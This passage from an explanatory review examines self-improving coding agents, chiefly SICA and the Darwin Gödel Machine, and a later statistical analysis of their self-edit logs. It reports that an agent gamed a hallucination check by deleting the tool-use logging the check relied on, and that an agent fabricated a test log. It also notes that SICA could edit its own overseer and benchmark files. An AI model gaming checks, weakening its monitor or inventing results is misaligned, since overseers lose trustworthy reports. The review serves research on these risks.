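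Repeating the original test with another hundred trials on MGSM would cost at most $1,500, given that Yin and colleagues paid $15 for a complete process.

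## The Self-Improving Coding Agent: letting the best version so far write the next one

A bad edit could end a whole run of Gödel Agent, because its current version existed only in the memory of a running program. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA, saves every version to disk and lets the best one so far write the next. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) report in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* that SICA solved 17% of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks before any self-edits, 53% after 14 and 51% after 15.

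The Self-Improving Coding Agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its base model and OpenAI's o3-mini for one helper. Models have since improved so much that the starting agent in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used a fairly small open model, solved 68.3% of a different 60-task subset before any self-editing.

### One round of the loop

Robeyns and colleagues wrote the first version of the agent by hand. It could open files and run terminal commands, but it could change a file only by overwriting all of it. A main agent handed work to three sub-agents, one each for coding, general problem solving and reasoning. Each sub-agent had its own conversation and passed back only its result, which kept the main agent's conversation short.

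Each round has four steps:

1. The system runs the newest version on all the benchmarks and stores the results in the archive.
2. It picks the version with the highest utility so far, which may be an older one.
3. That version studies the archive, chooses an improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code.
4. The edited copy becomes the newest version, and the next round begins by testing it.

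The parent therefore also makes the edits that produce its child. Every child enters the archive, however badly it scores, but a poor score keeps it from becoming a parent. According to the project notes on Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent* page, each version has its own folder for its code, its results and a log of the edit, so a bad child cannot damage its parent's files. Oddly, the published algorithm ends by returning the newest version, which has not yet run on any benchmark, instead of the best one.

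In one published log, the third step took about ten minutes. A sub-agent compared old results and recommended a tool for summarizing changes to files. Another wrote the tool and some tests, and corrected a faulty test. A third then checked the work. It seems to have tried running the whole new agent, but the command failed after two minutes, so it switched to a short script that tested only the new tool. The script passed, and the main agent submitted the edit. Robeyns and colleagues describe this as a check that passed after an initial problem. But the script didn't show that the rest of the agent still worked, and the only compulsory test, on the benchmarks, comes after the edit is submitted.

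### What counts as the best version

SICA's utility combines score, cost and time:

U = 0.5 · score + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, time / 300 s))

The score lies between 0 and 1. If the agent reaches the 300-second limit on a task, the system stops it and halves U, which leaves some credit for work already done.

A correct answer that costs $2 and takes 150 seconds scores 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.825. A wrong answer at the same cost and time scores 0.325, but a wrong answer that takes 15 seconds and costs 20 cents scores about 0.48. That is more than the 0.35 for a $2 run that has a correct solution when it hits the time limit. An edit that makes the agent give up early on tasks it cannot solve would therefore raise its utility without helping it solve more tasks.

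### Fifteen edits, one at a time

Besides the SWE-bench tasks, the benchmark set included 50 competition-style programming problems from LiveCodeBench and two sets of tasks made for the experiment. In one set, the agent had to edit a file until it matched a later version, and in the other, it had to find where a program defines a particular name (a symbol).

The paper gives average scores, costs and times for each version, but not utilities. The last column below is a rough estimate of utility from those averages. It weights the four benchmarks equally and ignores the penalty for running out of time.

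| Version | Edit that produced it | SWE-bench subset | Cost per task | Time per task | Estimated utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Written by hand | 17% | $1.91 | 130 s | 0.59 |
| 1 | "Smart" editor that chooses how to make each change | 14% | $1.71 | 124 s | 0.60 |
| 2 | Quicker tool for overwriting files | 17% | $2.45 | 151 s | 0.56 |
| 3 | Smart editor that can change only the lines that differ | 22% | $1.84 | 127 s | 0.60 |
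| 4 | Simpler tests for the code that verifies changes | 38% | $2.70 | 148 s | 0.57 |
| 5 | Tool that summarizes relevant code | 30% | $2.17 | 135 s | 0.59 |
| 6 | Clean-up of the smart editor's input | 37% | $2.21 | 134 s | 0.62 |
| 7 | Tracking of file contents to verify edits | 33% | $2.15 | 135 s | 0.61 |
| 8 | Less surrounding text when showing a change | 27% | $2.03 | 129 s | 0.61 |
| 9 | Symbol locator that analyzes the structure of code | 47% | $2.03 | 126 s | 0.64 |
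| 10 | Special routing for file-editing tasks | 46% | $1.77 | 107 s | 0.67 |
| 11 | Special handling of files over 100 KB | 44% | $2.25 | 130 s | 0.64 |
| 12 | Symbol locator that also uses text search | 44% | $1.58 | 104 s | 0.67 |
| 13 | Less surrounding text, chosen by analyzing the code | 27% | $1.66 | 113 s | 0.63 |
| 14 | Symbol locator that analyzes only relevant passages | 53% | $2.20 | 117 s | 0.66 |
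| 15 | Not named | 51% | $1.70 | 115 s | 0.68 |

From one version to the next, the SWE-bench score rose six times, fell eight times and stayed level once, but the overall rise is clear. The first four versions averaged about 18%, the next five 33% and the last seven about 45%, including the bad version 13.

Changes from one version to the next are harder to interpret, because with 50 tasks chance can easily move a score by several points. Fifty pass-or-fail tasks can also give only even percentages, so scores such as 17% and 53% suggest repeated runs, missing tasks or some other adjustment. Version 4's score jumped 16 points after an edit that, by its description, only simplified some tests to make the code easier to maintain. I doubt that this edit caused the jump. The same version's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 64% to 54%.

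The symbol locator in version 9 is the most convincing success. An agent can hardly fix a function it hasn't found, so the tool could plausibly help with real bug reports. The SWE-bench score rose from 27% to 47% and the score for locating symbols from 33% to 40%, and most later versions kept the gains.

The largest drop came with version 13, which showed the model less of the text around each change to save tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The score fell from 44% to 27%, then rose to 53% with version 14, which had a faster symbol locator. Version 14 was probably built from version 12 rather than version 13, because version 12 had a higher estimated utility and had introduced the locator that version 14 refined. Measured from version 12, the gain is nine points rather than 26.

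By the same estimate, seven of the 15 edits produced a new best version, the first two by tiny margins. Version 14 had the highest SWE-bench score but was not the best overall because it cost more per task than version 12. The two are close enough that different benchmark weights could change their order. Robeyns and colleagues do not name each version's parent, so these lines of descent are inferences.

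All 15 scored children could run and change files, since each solved at least 82% of the file-editing tasks. The crash rate may still be above zero, because the published results don't count attempts that broke down before producing a version. The scores come from a single run, which cost about $7,000, so they can't show how often another run would end as well.

Part of the rise from 17% probably came from the agent finishing more tasks within the 300-second limit. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the limit probably held down the early scores, especially on SWE-bench, and that much of the initial gain came from faster file editing and lower costs. The same edits might have gained fewer points if every task had had an hour.

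### Early ideas that kept returning

SICA had trouble thinking of new, workable improvements. A bad idea led to a long editing session and then an even more expensive run through the benchmarks. The failed version stayed in the archive and could in principle serve as an example of what to avoid, but Robeyns and colleagues found that early ideas often led to variations on the same theme. They mention runs in which the agent kept returning to caching open files, and a poor first suggestion lowered the quality of later ones. The to-do list in the project notes on Ecosyste.ms includes reducing this variation between runs.

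The main run has a similar pattern. Ten of its 14 named edits were about changing files or checking those changes, although the first version already scored 82% on file editing. The other four were about finding or summarizing code, and three of those were the successive symbol locators behind versions 9, 12 and 14.

The agent even retried an idea that had already failed. Version 8 reduced the text shown around each change, and the SWE-bench score fell from 33% to 27%. Five versions later, the agent tried a more elaborate form of the same idea and again scored 27%. The earlier result was in the archive, but version 8 had also been slightly cheaper and faster than version 7, so an agent looking for savings might have considered it promising.

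Always picking the best version may narrow the search further. A greedy variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine that follows this rule reached 39.7% on SWE-bench, compared with 50.0% for the full system, according to the survey in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026).

### Little gain on reasoning problems

In a separate experiment, the agent worked on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and science questions from GPQA Diamond. Its edits included a symbolic calculator, a geometry specialist and an independent verifier for mathematics. Its average accuracy changed little over the nine edits.

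Robeyns and colleagues attribute this to how the scaffold and the base model interact. In many runs the main agent passed the question to the sub-agent that used o3-mini, so most of the scaffold went unused. They also suspect that some new components lowered the score by interrupting the chain of thought that o3-mini had learned in training.

With high reasoning effort, o3-mini alone scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA, an average of 83%, while the agent averaged 76% across the two. Zhou calls this a "critical negative result" but compares the agent's 76% with the 87%, which covers only AIME. The seven-point gap between the averages suggests that a better scaffold could have scored higher. An edit that sent each question straight to o3-mini and returned its answer unchanged might have closed most of the gap, provided that the o3-mini sub-agent used the same reasoning effort and had enough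 time.

The coding run also brought uneven gains. The agent's LiveCodeBench score rose only from 65% to 71%, with several dips along the way. Its score for locating symbols rose from 35% to 40%. The researchers blame the low symbol-location scores on faulty tasks, some of which asked for definitions in software that was not installed.

### The overseer, the limits and the container

SICA's most unusual safeguard is a second language-model process, the overseer, which runs alongside the agent. It receives a record of which sub-agents are running, what they have written and which tools they have called, and it looks for loops, repeated work and departures from the task. It can send a message to a running agent or, in serious cases, cancel it, but its instructions require at least one warning first. In one example from the paper, the overseer cancels a coding sub-agent that kept failing to install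 a program, and advises the main agent to start another with clearer instructions.

The overseer also watches for a mistake specific to self-editing. An agent that rewrites its editing tool on disk still has the old tool in memory, so calling the tool to test it runs the old code. This can make a broken edit look fine or a good one look useless. The overseer is instructed to step in at once and tell the agent either to start the new version as a separate program or to write a test script for it.

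But SICA can also edit the overseer's code. An edit could make the overseer less likely to catch problems, and the benchmark scores would show this only if they fell. The agent's code folder also contains the files that define the benchmarks, though not the program that runs the loop. Unless that program always scores with the original files, a careless edit could change the test as well as the agent.

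The limits of 300 seconds and $10 per task deal with slow or wasteful agents, but they apply to benchmark tasks, not to self-editing, which can take about an hour. Users also have to run SICA inside a Docker container, an isolated environment that limits how its terminal commands can affect the rest of the computer. The container protects the user's files from accidental changes but doesn't stop the agent from damaging its own code.

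A web page displays every action and sub-agent call so that humans can supervise the agent. Robeyns and colleagues also suggest adding safety tests to the benchmarks, so that each version has to take them before it can edit the next.

### The run that stalled at 45% of its budget

Wang, Piękos and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology later used SICA as a baseline for their own self-editing system in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026). GPT-5 wrote the self-edits, and the cheaper GPT-5 mini attempted 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each method was limited to 800 evaluations, each consisting of one agent attempting one task.

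After 360 evaluations, or 45% of the budget, SICA repeatedly stopped with the error "query length out-of-LLM-context-window" while trying to improve itself. The agent was sending the model more text than it could accept at once. Wang and colleagues list the running time as "infinite loop" in their results table. SICA tests every new version on all 60 tasks, so 360 evaluations cover six versions, presumably the starting agent and five children. The best of them solved 50.0% of the tasks, ten percentage points more than the starting agent.

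The paper and its appendices do not explain what made the text too long. SICA's editor can access the entire archive and may have tried to read too much of it as it grew. Or a self-edit may have caused the problem, for example by removing a limit on how much text a tool returns. Rerunning the stuck version with an empty archive would help distinguish these possibilities. If it still sent too much text, the fault would probably be in its code or in the task itself.

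The rule for choosing parents could have turned either fault into an endless loop. If the best version fails to produce a child, nothing new enters the archive, so the same version remains the best and is chosen again. The loop would end only if the model gave a different answer.

This experiment is better evidence about SICA's way of choosing parents than about SICA as originally built. Wang and colleagues started all three methods from the Darwin Gödel Machine's two-tool agent, which works in a single conversation. The original SICA had sub-agents to keep conversations short and an overseer to notice loops, which might have prevented this failure.

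SICA did finish its run on Polyglot, with different models, and its score rose from 20.3% to 25.4%. One of its two runs in this comparison stalled, but two runs are far too few to estimate a rate, and the number of failed attempts within the stalled run is unknown. A simple change could guard against such stalls by having the loop set the best version aside after a few failed attempts and let the next best one try.

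## The Darwin Gödel Machine: how many self-edits left a working agent

The Self-Improving Coding Agent always chose its best version as the next parent, so the whole run got stuck when that version did. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang et al., 2025; published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026) avoids relying on a single version. It stores every version that still works, including the poor ones, and any of them may become a parent. In the main run, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 attempts, although about half of those attempts failed to produce a working agent.

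### From parent to child

A run starts from the two-tool agent described earlier. An ordinary program outside the agents controls the run, and no agent can edit it. For each attempt at a self-edit, this program draws a parent from the archive and picks a task that the parent failed. It then sends o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, the parent's code, the log of its failed try, the patch it submitted, and the hidden tests with their results. o1 must propose one change that would make the agent better at coding in general and write it up like a GitHub issue. Some SWE-bench attempts began from a goal that the researchers had written in advance instead of a failed task, according to the later log analysis in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*.

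The parent then gets this issue as a programming task, which it has to solve by changing its own code. While editing, it runs on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The finished child uses the same model for SWE-bench tasks, but it uses OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, for Polyglot because Claude's rate limits would have slowed the experiments.

All three models are far behind today's. Liu and colleagues used a newer model and reached 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists that figure alongside the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50.0%.

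The controlling program first tests each child on ten tasks to check that it still runs and can still edit a codebase. It discards any child that fails. This check is the only requirement for joining the archive, so a child that passes is kept however few tasks it solved. On SWE-bench, the child then gets 50 more tasks, and another 140 if it solves over 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the best two in the archive. On Polyglot, a child gets 50 more tasks only if it solves more than four of the first ten.

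Rejecting broken agents early saves money. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, but the program can identify a broken one for about $60. A full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench still took two weeks and cost around $22,000.

The tasks are less varied than SWE-bench Verified as a whole. Of the 200 tasks given to the best agents, 153 concern the web framework Django, 25 the documentation tool Sphinx and 22 the astronomy library Astropy. The benchmark's other nine projects do not appear, and all ten tasks in the first round come from Django. A child agent whose testing tool worked only on Django projects could therefore do quite well.

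To try to prevent some kinds of breakage, Zhang and colleagues told o1 not to propose endless loops, which could leave an agent hanging, or install packages directly. For Polyglot they added warnings about the exact format of tool descriptions. A model provider may reject a whole request over one malformed tool description, and a child agent with such a tool would start normally but never get an answer from its model.

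Showing o1 the hidden tests is risky, because o1 could pass the answers to the parent agent, which could write them into its code. Zhang and colleagues read through the logs and edits and saw no sign of this. Every agent runs in an isolated environment with a time limit, but Zhang and colleagues warn in the notes to their published code that the agents' code may still do damage because the models are imperfect.

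### How the program draws a parent

Each agent in the archive has a weight, and its chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. For an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children, the weight is

w = s · h, with s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) and h = 1 / (1 + n)

The factor s is larger for agents with higher scores and rises most steeply around a score of 50%. The factor h is larger for agents with fewer working children, so the program does not keep returning to the same agent.

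An agent that solves 20% of its tasks and has no working children has s = 1 / (1 + e³), or about 0.047, and h = 1, so its weight is about 0.047. An agent that solves 50% and has four working children has s = 0.5 and h = 1/5, so its weight is 0.10. If the archive held only these two, the program would draw the better one about 68% of the time. After its tenth working child, the better agent's weight would be 0.045, slightly below the weaker agent's.

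Even an agent that solved nothing would have a weight of about 0.007, so the program could still choose it as a parent. It excludes only agents with a perfect score.

The formula counts only working children, so a parent that keeps producing broken ones loses no weight, and the program may waste several attempts on it. Unlike in the Self-Improving Coding Agent, though, another agent has some chance of being chosen next as long as the archive holds more than one.

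### Forty-one working agents from eighty attempts

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system. In the first, the starting agent makes every edit, so the editor never improves. The second, a greedy version, keeps the archive but always picks the best agent as the parent. The third has no archive and always edits its newest working agent. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a child with basic editing ability on SWE-bench, and the best score on each benchmark's test subset. The counts are those shares multiplied by the 80 attempts in each run.

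| System | Working children | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 51.3% (41 of 80) | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed editor | 32.5% (26 of 80) | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy choice of parent | not reported | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 32.5% (26 of 80) | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Thirty-nine attempts failed in the full run, and 54 failed in each of the two runs with lower shares. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* gives a slightly lower figure of 49% for the full system. The published share does not separate children that would not run from children that ran but could no longer edit, so the crash rate alone could be much lower than 49%.

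Gödel Agent terminated unexpectedly in 4% of its trials, but that figure isn't directly comparable to the Darwin Gödel Machine's much higher rate of broken children. The 4% is a share of whole runs, whereas a broken child is only one failed attempt within a run. The child also faces a harder test, because it has to navigate a real codebase with its new tools, while many of Gödel Agent's edits rewrote only a short function for solving mathematics problems.

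The difference between 41 and 26 working children is probably not due to chance. If every attempt in both runs had the same independent chance of success, a gap of 15 or more would appear about one time in fifty. But children inherit their parents' faults, so the attempts were not independent. The researchers also ran each version only once on SWE-bench.

The fixed editor may have produced fewer working children because its editing tool can change a file only by rewriting all of it. As its descendants gain features, their files get longer, so the model has more text to copy in each edit and more chances to drop a line. A parent that has already acquired a better editing tool can change a few lines without rewriting the rest.

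The same explanation could apply to the run without an archive. Its agents did edit themselves, but none scored above about 23% on SWE-bench, so they may have been little better at editing than the starting agent.

### What the archive and the self-editing added

In the table, greedy selection, which can always return to the best version so far, scored 16.7 points higher on SWE-bench than the run without an archive. Letting weaker agents become parents as well added another 10.3 points. On Polyglot, the two gains were 16 and 8 points. This suggests that most of the archive's benefit comes from preserving good versions, and that exploring from weaker ones adds a smaller but useful gain.

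The run with a fixed editor nearly doubled the starting score on SWE-bench, and the self-editing run scored 11 points higher. Some of that difference may be because self-editing produced 41 working agents and the fixed editor produced 26, which gave the self-editing run more chances of a good one.

The two reduced versions, one with a fixed editor and one without an archive, each cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full run, presumably in part because more of the full system's children reached the longer tests. The reduced versions might have caught up a little with the same budget. Zhang and colleagues doubt that extra money would close the gap, and the fixed editor's gains did taper off quickly after its early attempts.

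OpenHands, a hand-designed agent, matched this result with a score of 51.0% on the same 200 tasks, using the same version of Claude.

### When only the newest version survives

The system without an archive still has the ten-task gate. If a child cannot edit code, the program drops it and the parent tries again. But a child that can still edit code replaces its parent even if it solves half as many tasks, because this version doesn't check whether the child is better.

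A child with the faulty editing tool from the earlier example, which drops the last line of any long file, could pass that gate. The parent, whose tool still worked, would then be gone, and the child would write the next self-edit with the faulty tool.

An archive confines this damage to one branch, because the program can still draw the parent and its other descendants. The selection formula does little to steer attempts away from a damaged child. If the parent solves 30% of its tasks and the damaged child 20%, the parent has a weight of 0.060 after this one working child and the child has 0.047, so the program is only slightly more likely to draw the parent.

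Zhang and colleagues similarly explain that when only the latest agent is kept, a poor self-edit makes later improvements harder. In their SWE-bench run without an archive, up to 26 working edits in a row gained about three points. On Polyglot, the best score never rose above the starting 14.0%.

### Six edits and two drops

In the full run, only six edits separate the starting agent from the best SWE-bench agent. In the order in which Zhang and colleagues print them, they gave the agent:

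1. a check that its patch changes something besides test files, with up to three tries
2. a way to view part of a file
3. a way to replace one exact passage in a file
4. a summary of earlier messages when the conversation grows too long for the model
5. up to three candidate solutions per task, which it compares by running the project's existing tests
6. a record of earlier candidates and their test results, which it reads before writing the next one

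The best agent did not descend from the other 35 working children, though some of them may have been good agents.

The best agent of the run descended from two agents, created at iterations 4 and 56, that each scored lower than their parents. Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that some weaker ancestors were instrumental in later breakthroughs. A simpler search that always built on the best version might have discarded these ancestors.

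Either drop could have been chance, given how much scores on 60 tasks vary between tests. An acceptance gate that rejected every edit with a lower score would have ended this line of edits, discarding a useful intermediate step if the drop was real or a harmless edit if it was chance.

### Two versions of the same editing tool

A good idea can also fail because of how it is carried out. Zhang and colleagues compare agents 6 and 24 from the SWE-bench run, whose edits were both meant to let the agent change part of a file without rewriting all of it. Agent 6 solved 23.3% of its tasks and agent 24 solved 40.5%. They attribute the gap to differences in the suggestions the parents received and in the resulting code, but they did not test which difference mattered.

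Agent 6 kept the command for overwriting a file and added two modes, one that changes lines by number and one that replaces a piece of text. Agent 24 replaced the overwriting command with a single command that swaps an old passage for a new one.

The code suggests several reasons why agent 6 did worse:

- Its text mode replaces every match. Changing 42 to 100 would also turn 142 into 1100. Agent 24's command refuses to act unless the old passage appears exactly once, and tells the model how many matches it found.
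- If the text to be replaced is not in the file, agent 6's tool changes nothing and still reports success. The model then carries on as if its fix were in place.
- A safety check compares the file before and after a partial edit. It rejects the edit if the first three or last three lines have changed too much, so it would usually refuse a new function at the end of a file.

Agent 6 could still overwrite whole files, which may be why it scored about as well as the starting agent rather than worse.

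The safety check probably came from o1's suggestion. One suggestion is to add line-based or token-based editing, with safeguards to confirm that the surrounding code stays intact, but it doesn't specify how. The other describes the replacement command almost completely, including what to do when the passage is missing or appears twice. The paper prints the detailed suggestion under agent 6 and the vague one under agent 24, but each agent's code matches the other's suggestion, so the labels were probably swapped.

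The comparison is not quite fair to agent 6. Agent 24 inherited a tool that could already show part of a file, while agent 6 started from the original tool. If the edits are printed in the order they happened, agent 24 had also inherited the patch check and the extra tries. The scores also seem to come from different sets of tasks, because 23.3% is 14 out of 60 and 40.5% is 81 out of 200. Testing both editing tools in otherwise identical agents on the same tasks would show how much of the 17-point gap comes from the tools.

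The best Polyglot agent has a faulty editing tool too. One of its ancestors gained a command that inserts text at a given line number. A later self-edit moved the insertion point one line down. Since the command still rejects line numbers below 1, the agent can no longer use it to add text above the first line of a file, where programs often import libraries. The fault may have survived because the agent could get the same result by replacing the first line.

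### Repeat runs, new models and new tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot. The best agents averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If each score is a share of 50 tasks, this fits results of 38%, 42% and 42%. All three would be well above the fixed editor's 28.0% and the greedy version's 30.0%, so the full system's lead on Polyglot is unlikely to be luck. The paper reports no repeat runs for SWE-bench, which would have cost $22,000 each.

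The Polyglot scores on the subset are probably too high, though. When Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from the main run on all 225 exercises, it solved 30.7%, compared with 38.0% on the subset. The full set is not much harder, since the starting agent solved 14.2% of it and 14.0% of the subset. The gap probably arose because the best agent was selected using its score on the subset's 50 tasks. The best of many agents will usually have been lucky on some of those tasks, or its edits may suit them in particular. The 50.0% on SWE-bench is based on more tasks, which should reduce the effect of luck, but scores on those tasks were also used to select the best agent.

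Zhang and colleagues also moved the best agents to other base models and to the other benchmark, without further edits:

| Best agent from | Tested on | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench run | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench run | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench run | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot run | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
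| Polyglot run | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot run | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper concludes that the improvements are general. The agent from the SWE-bench run supports this well. It gained at least ten points in every new setting, and on Polyglot it came within two points of the agent that had evolved on that benchmark. These gains are also good evidence against the worry that o1 had leaked answers from the hidden tests, because leaked answers would not have helped on a different benchmark.

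The agent from the Polyglot run is a much weaker case. With either version of Claude it gained just over one percentage point, or about three of the 225 exercises, which could easily be chance. Its main new features run the tests, show the model what failed and let it try again. Perhaps Claude already did much of this by itself, so the new scaffold helped only o3-mini.

### A perfect score without a fix

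The researchers also used the system on a problem with its own agents. In long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one case Sakana AI describes, the agent made up the log of a test run. The log became part of the conversation, and the agent later took it as proof that its code had passed. An agent that does this while editing itself could submit a broken child after wrongly concluding that it had tested it, which may account for some of the failed attempts.

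In this experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran 150 iterations and scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided inventing tool use in three SWE-bench tasks. The score depended on log entries that the agent's own code wrote whenever it actually used a tool. One agent reached 1.67 through a partial but genuine fix. Another scored the full 2.0 after only two edits, the second of which removed this logging. The check could then no longer detect invented tool use, although the model could still invent tool results.

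The researchers had told the agents to leave those records alone and had hidden the checking code. Agents gamed the score more often when that code was not hidden. The ten-task gate would not stop such an edit, because the child still runs and can still change code. Its high score would normally make it more likely to be chosen as a parent. Zhang and colleagues caught it because the archive records every change, so they could read what the edit had done.

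## What the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs show about single edits

In the main run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. That score comes from the best of dozens of agents, so it shows little about what an ordinary self-edit did. Zhang and colleagues' code page links to their experiment logs. In October 2026, Rong He's *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* used those logs to examine the edits one by one.

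The logs cover six runs: the full system, the version with a fixed editor, and the version without an archive, each on SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot. The log of the Polyglot run without an archive is incomplete, with only 20 attempts. For every agent, Rong He recovered the parent, the failed task or goal that prompted the edit, o1's proposal, and the agent's result on each task.

### Seven tasks repaired and six broken

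An edit can repair some tasks and break others, so its effect on the score is a balance. Let F be the set of tasks that the parent failed, N the number of tasks that both parent and child attempted, and Y(t) the child's result on task t, which is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one. The net score change is

Δ = [ Σ Y(t) over tasks in F − Σ (1 − Y(t)) over tasks not in F ] / N

The sum over F counts the failures that the child repaired, and the other sum counts the correct answers that it broke.

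In the full system's SWE-bench run, a typical edit produced an agent that solved about 7 tasks its parent had failed and failed about 6 its parent had solved, out of 58. More than a fifth of the new agent's results differed from its parent's, but its overall score hardly changed. Some of these differences are due to chance.

The rounded counts give a net change of (7 − 6) / 58, or 1.7 percentage points, but Rong He reports an average of +1.1. Rounding can explain the gap. A change of 1.1 points on 58 tasks is about 0.6 of a task, and averages of 6.8 repairs and 6.2 breakages, for example, would differ by that much and still round to 7 and 6. The number of shared tasks also varies from pair to pair, so the average change need not match one calculated from typical counts.

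| SWE-bench run | Edits scored | Average net change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 39 | +1.1 points | 7.2 points |
| Fixed editor | 24 | −0.7 points | 6.9 points |
| No archive | 25 | +0.1 points | 3.3 points |

All three averages are close to zero. With 39 edits and a standard deviation of 7.2 points, the standard error of the full system's average is about 1.2 points, so a true average of zero would fit the data well. The table also leaves out every attempt that failed to produce a working agent, about half of all attempts in the full run. An average over all attempts would be lower if it counted each broken agent as a loss.

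Breakages also matter more as an agent improves. Suppose every edit repairs 10% of the parent's failures and breaks 10% of its correct answers. If the parent solves 12 of 60 tasks, its child gains 4.8 tasks and loses 1.2. If the parent solves 48, the child gains 1.2 and loses 4.8. This may partly explain why the average change in score fell by 2.1 points every ten generations (batches of attempts run in parallel) in the full run.

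### Separating real effects from chance

A standard deviation of 7.2 points means that many edits moved the score a lot, up or down. Some of that movement is noise, which is usually measured by testing the same agent several times. The logs contain only one test per agent, so Rong He used the run without an archive as a substitute. Its 25 scored edits changed the score by almost exactly zero on average and varied much less than the edits in the other runs. If none of them changed the agent's real ability, their whole spread of 3.3 points was noise.

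Independent sources of variation add up as squares, so taking this noise out of the full run leaves

real spread = √(7.2² − 3.3²) ≈ 6.4 points

The same calculation gives 6.1 points for the fixed editor, so most of the variation was probably real. Some edits made the agent several points better and others several points worse, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. For every extra point a parent scored, its child also scored 0.65 points more on average, which would not happen if the differences between parents were pure noise.

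This method assumes that the noise was about the same in every run. It could have been larger in the full run, because an agent that solves half its tasks probably has more borderline tasks than one that solves a fifth. If the noise varied with the score as it does for coin tosses, it would be about 4.1 points for an agent at 50%, compared with 3.3 at 20%, and the real spread would still be about 6 points. If some edits in the run without an archive did have an effect, the noise was smaller than 3.3 points and the real spread was larger than 6.4.

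The run without an archive also limits how good the average edit can have been. Every working child there replaced its parent, good or bad, so the score after K working edits is the starting score plus all their effects and some noise:

s_K = s_0 + δ_1 + … + δ_K + ε_K

If the 26 working edits had added one point each on average, the run would have ended near 46%, but its best score was 23.3%. Rong He simulated the run with different average gains per edit, letting the real effects vary with a spread of 2 points. At an average gain of about 0.45 points, the chance of a best score that low fell below 5%. If every edit had the same effect, a gain of 0.1 points was enough to bring the chance below 5%. The simulations don't rule out smaller gains.

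### Whether an edit fixed the failure that prompted it

Most edits began with one of the parent's failed tasks. If that failure really guided the edit, the child should solve the task more often than it solves the parent's other failures. Rong He calls this tendency directedness. For an edit prompted by task e,

d = Y(e) − average of Y(t) over the other tasks in F

and directedness is the average of d over all the edits. If a child solves the prompting task and 4 of the parent's 40 other failures, d is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If it solves the same 4 but not the prompting task, d is −0.1.

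The test works because the controlling program drew the task that prompted each edit at random from the parent's failures. On average that task was no easier than the others, so a higher repair rate on it would have to come from the edit. The idea goes back to Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück, who asked in 1943 whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or the virus only selects existing mutants.

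Across the six runs, 145 edits were prompted by a failed task and produced a working child that later attempted the same task. The children repaired 12 of these prompting tasks. Rong He estimated the number expected by chance at 16.4, by adding up the share of the parent's failures that each child solved. The children solved 8.3% of the prompting tasks and 11.6% of the other failures, a difference of −3.3 points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.0). In the full system's SWE-bench run, none of the 23 edits of this kind repaired the task that prompted it, compared with about three expected by chance.

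An ordinary significance test assumes that the edits do not affect one another. Here they do, because one edit influences which parents and failures come up later. Rong He therefore used a method that works like a series of fair bets. The bettor starts with 1 unit and stakes a fraction λ on each edit repairing its prompting task:

E = average over λ of Π (1 + λ(y − q))

The variable y is 1 if the edit repaired the task and 0 otherwise, and q is the share of the parent's failures that the child solved. With q = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, a repair multiplies the stake by 1.45 and a failure multiplies it by 0.95. The expected factor is 0.1 × 1.45 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1, so without directedness the bettor expects no profit, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. After betting on the logs, the bettor had 0.15 units.

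A result like this means little if the test could not have found an effect. Rong He calculated that a simpler reference test on the same data would have had a 72% chance of detecting a 6-point advantage for the prompting task, 89% for 8 points and 96% for 10 points. A 10-point advantage would nearly double the repair rate. The logs therefore make a large advantage unlikely, but the test could easily have missed a gain of two or three points.

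The feedback could still have been useful even though edits showed no advantage on the tasks that prompted them. An edit that helps with every failure equally would show no such advantage, and o1 had instructions to propose general improvements. The agent that wrote the code never saw the failed task. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures, from two projects and two parents, led o1 to propose the same change, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting the whole file. An edit can also remove one obstacle to solving a task but leave another, which the test would count as a failure.

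Rong He also found no detectable effect of edits on tasks similar to the one that prompted them. The analysis compared languages on Polyglot, where a failure in Rust might lead to better handling of Rust in general, and projects on SWE-bench.

### Goals written by the designers

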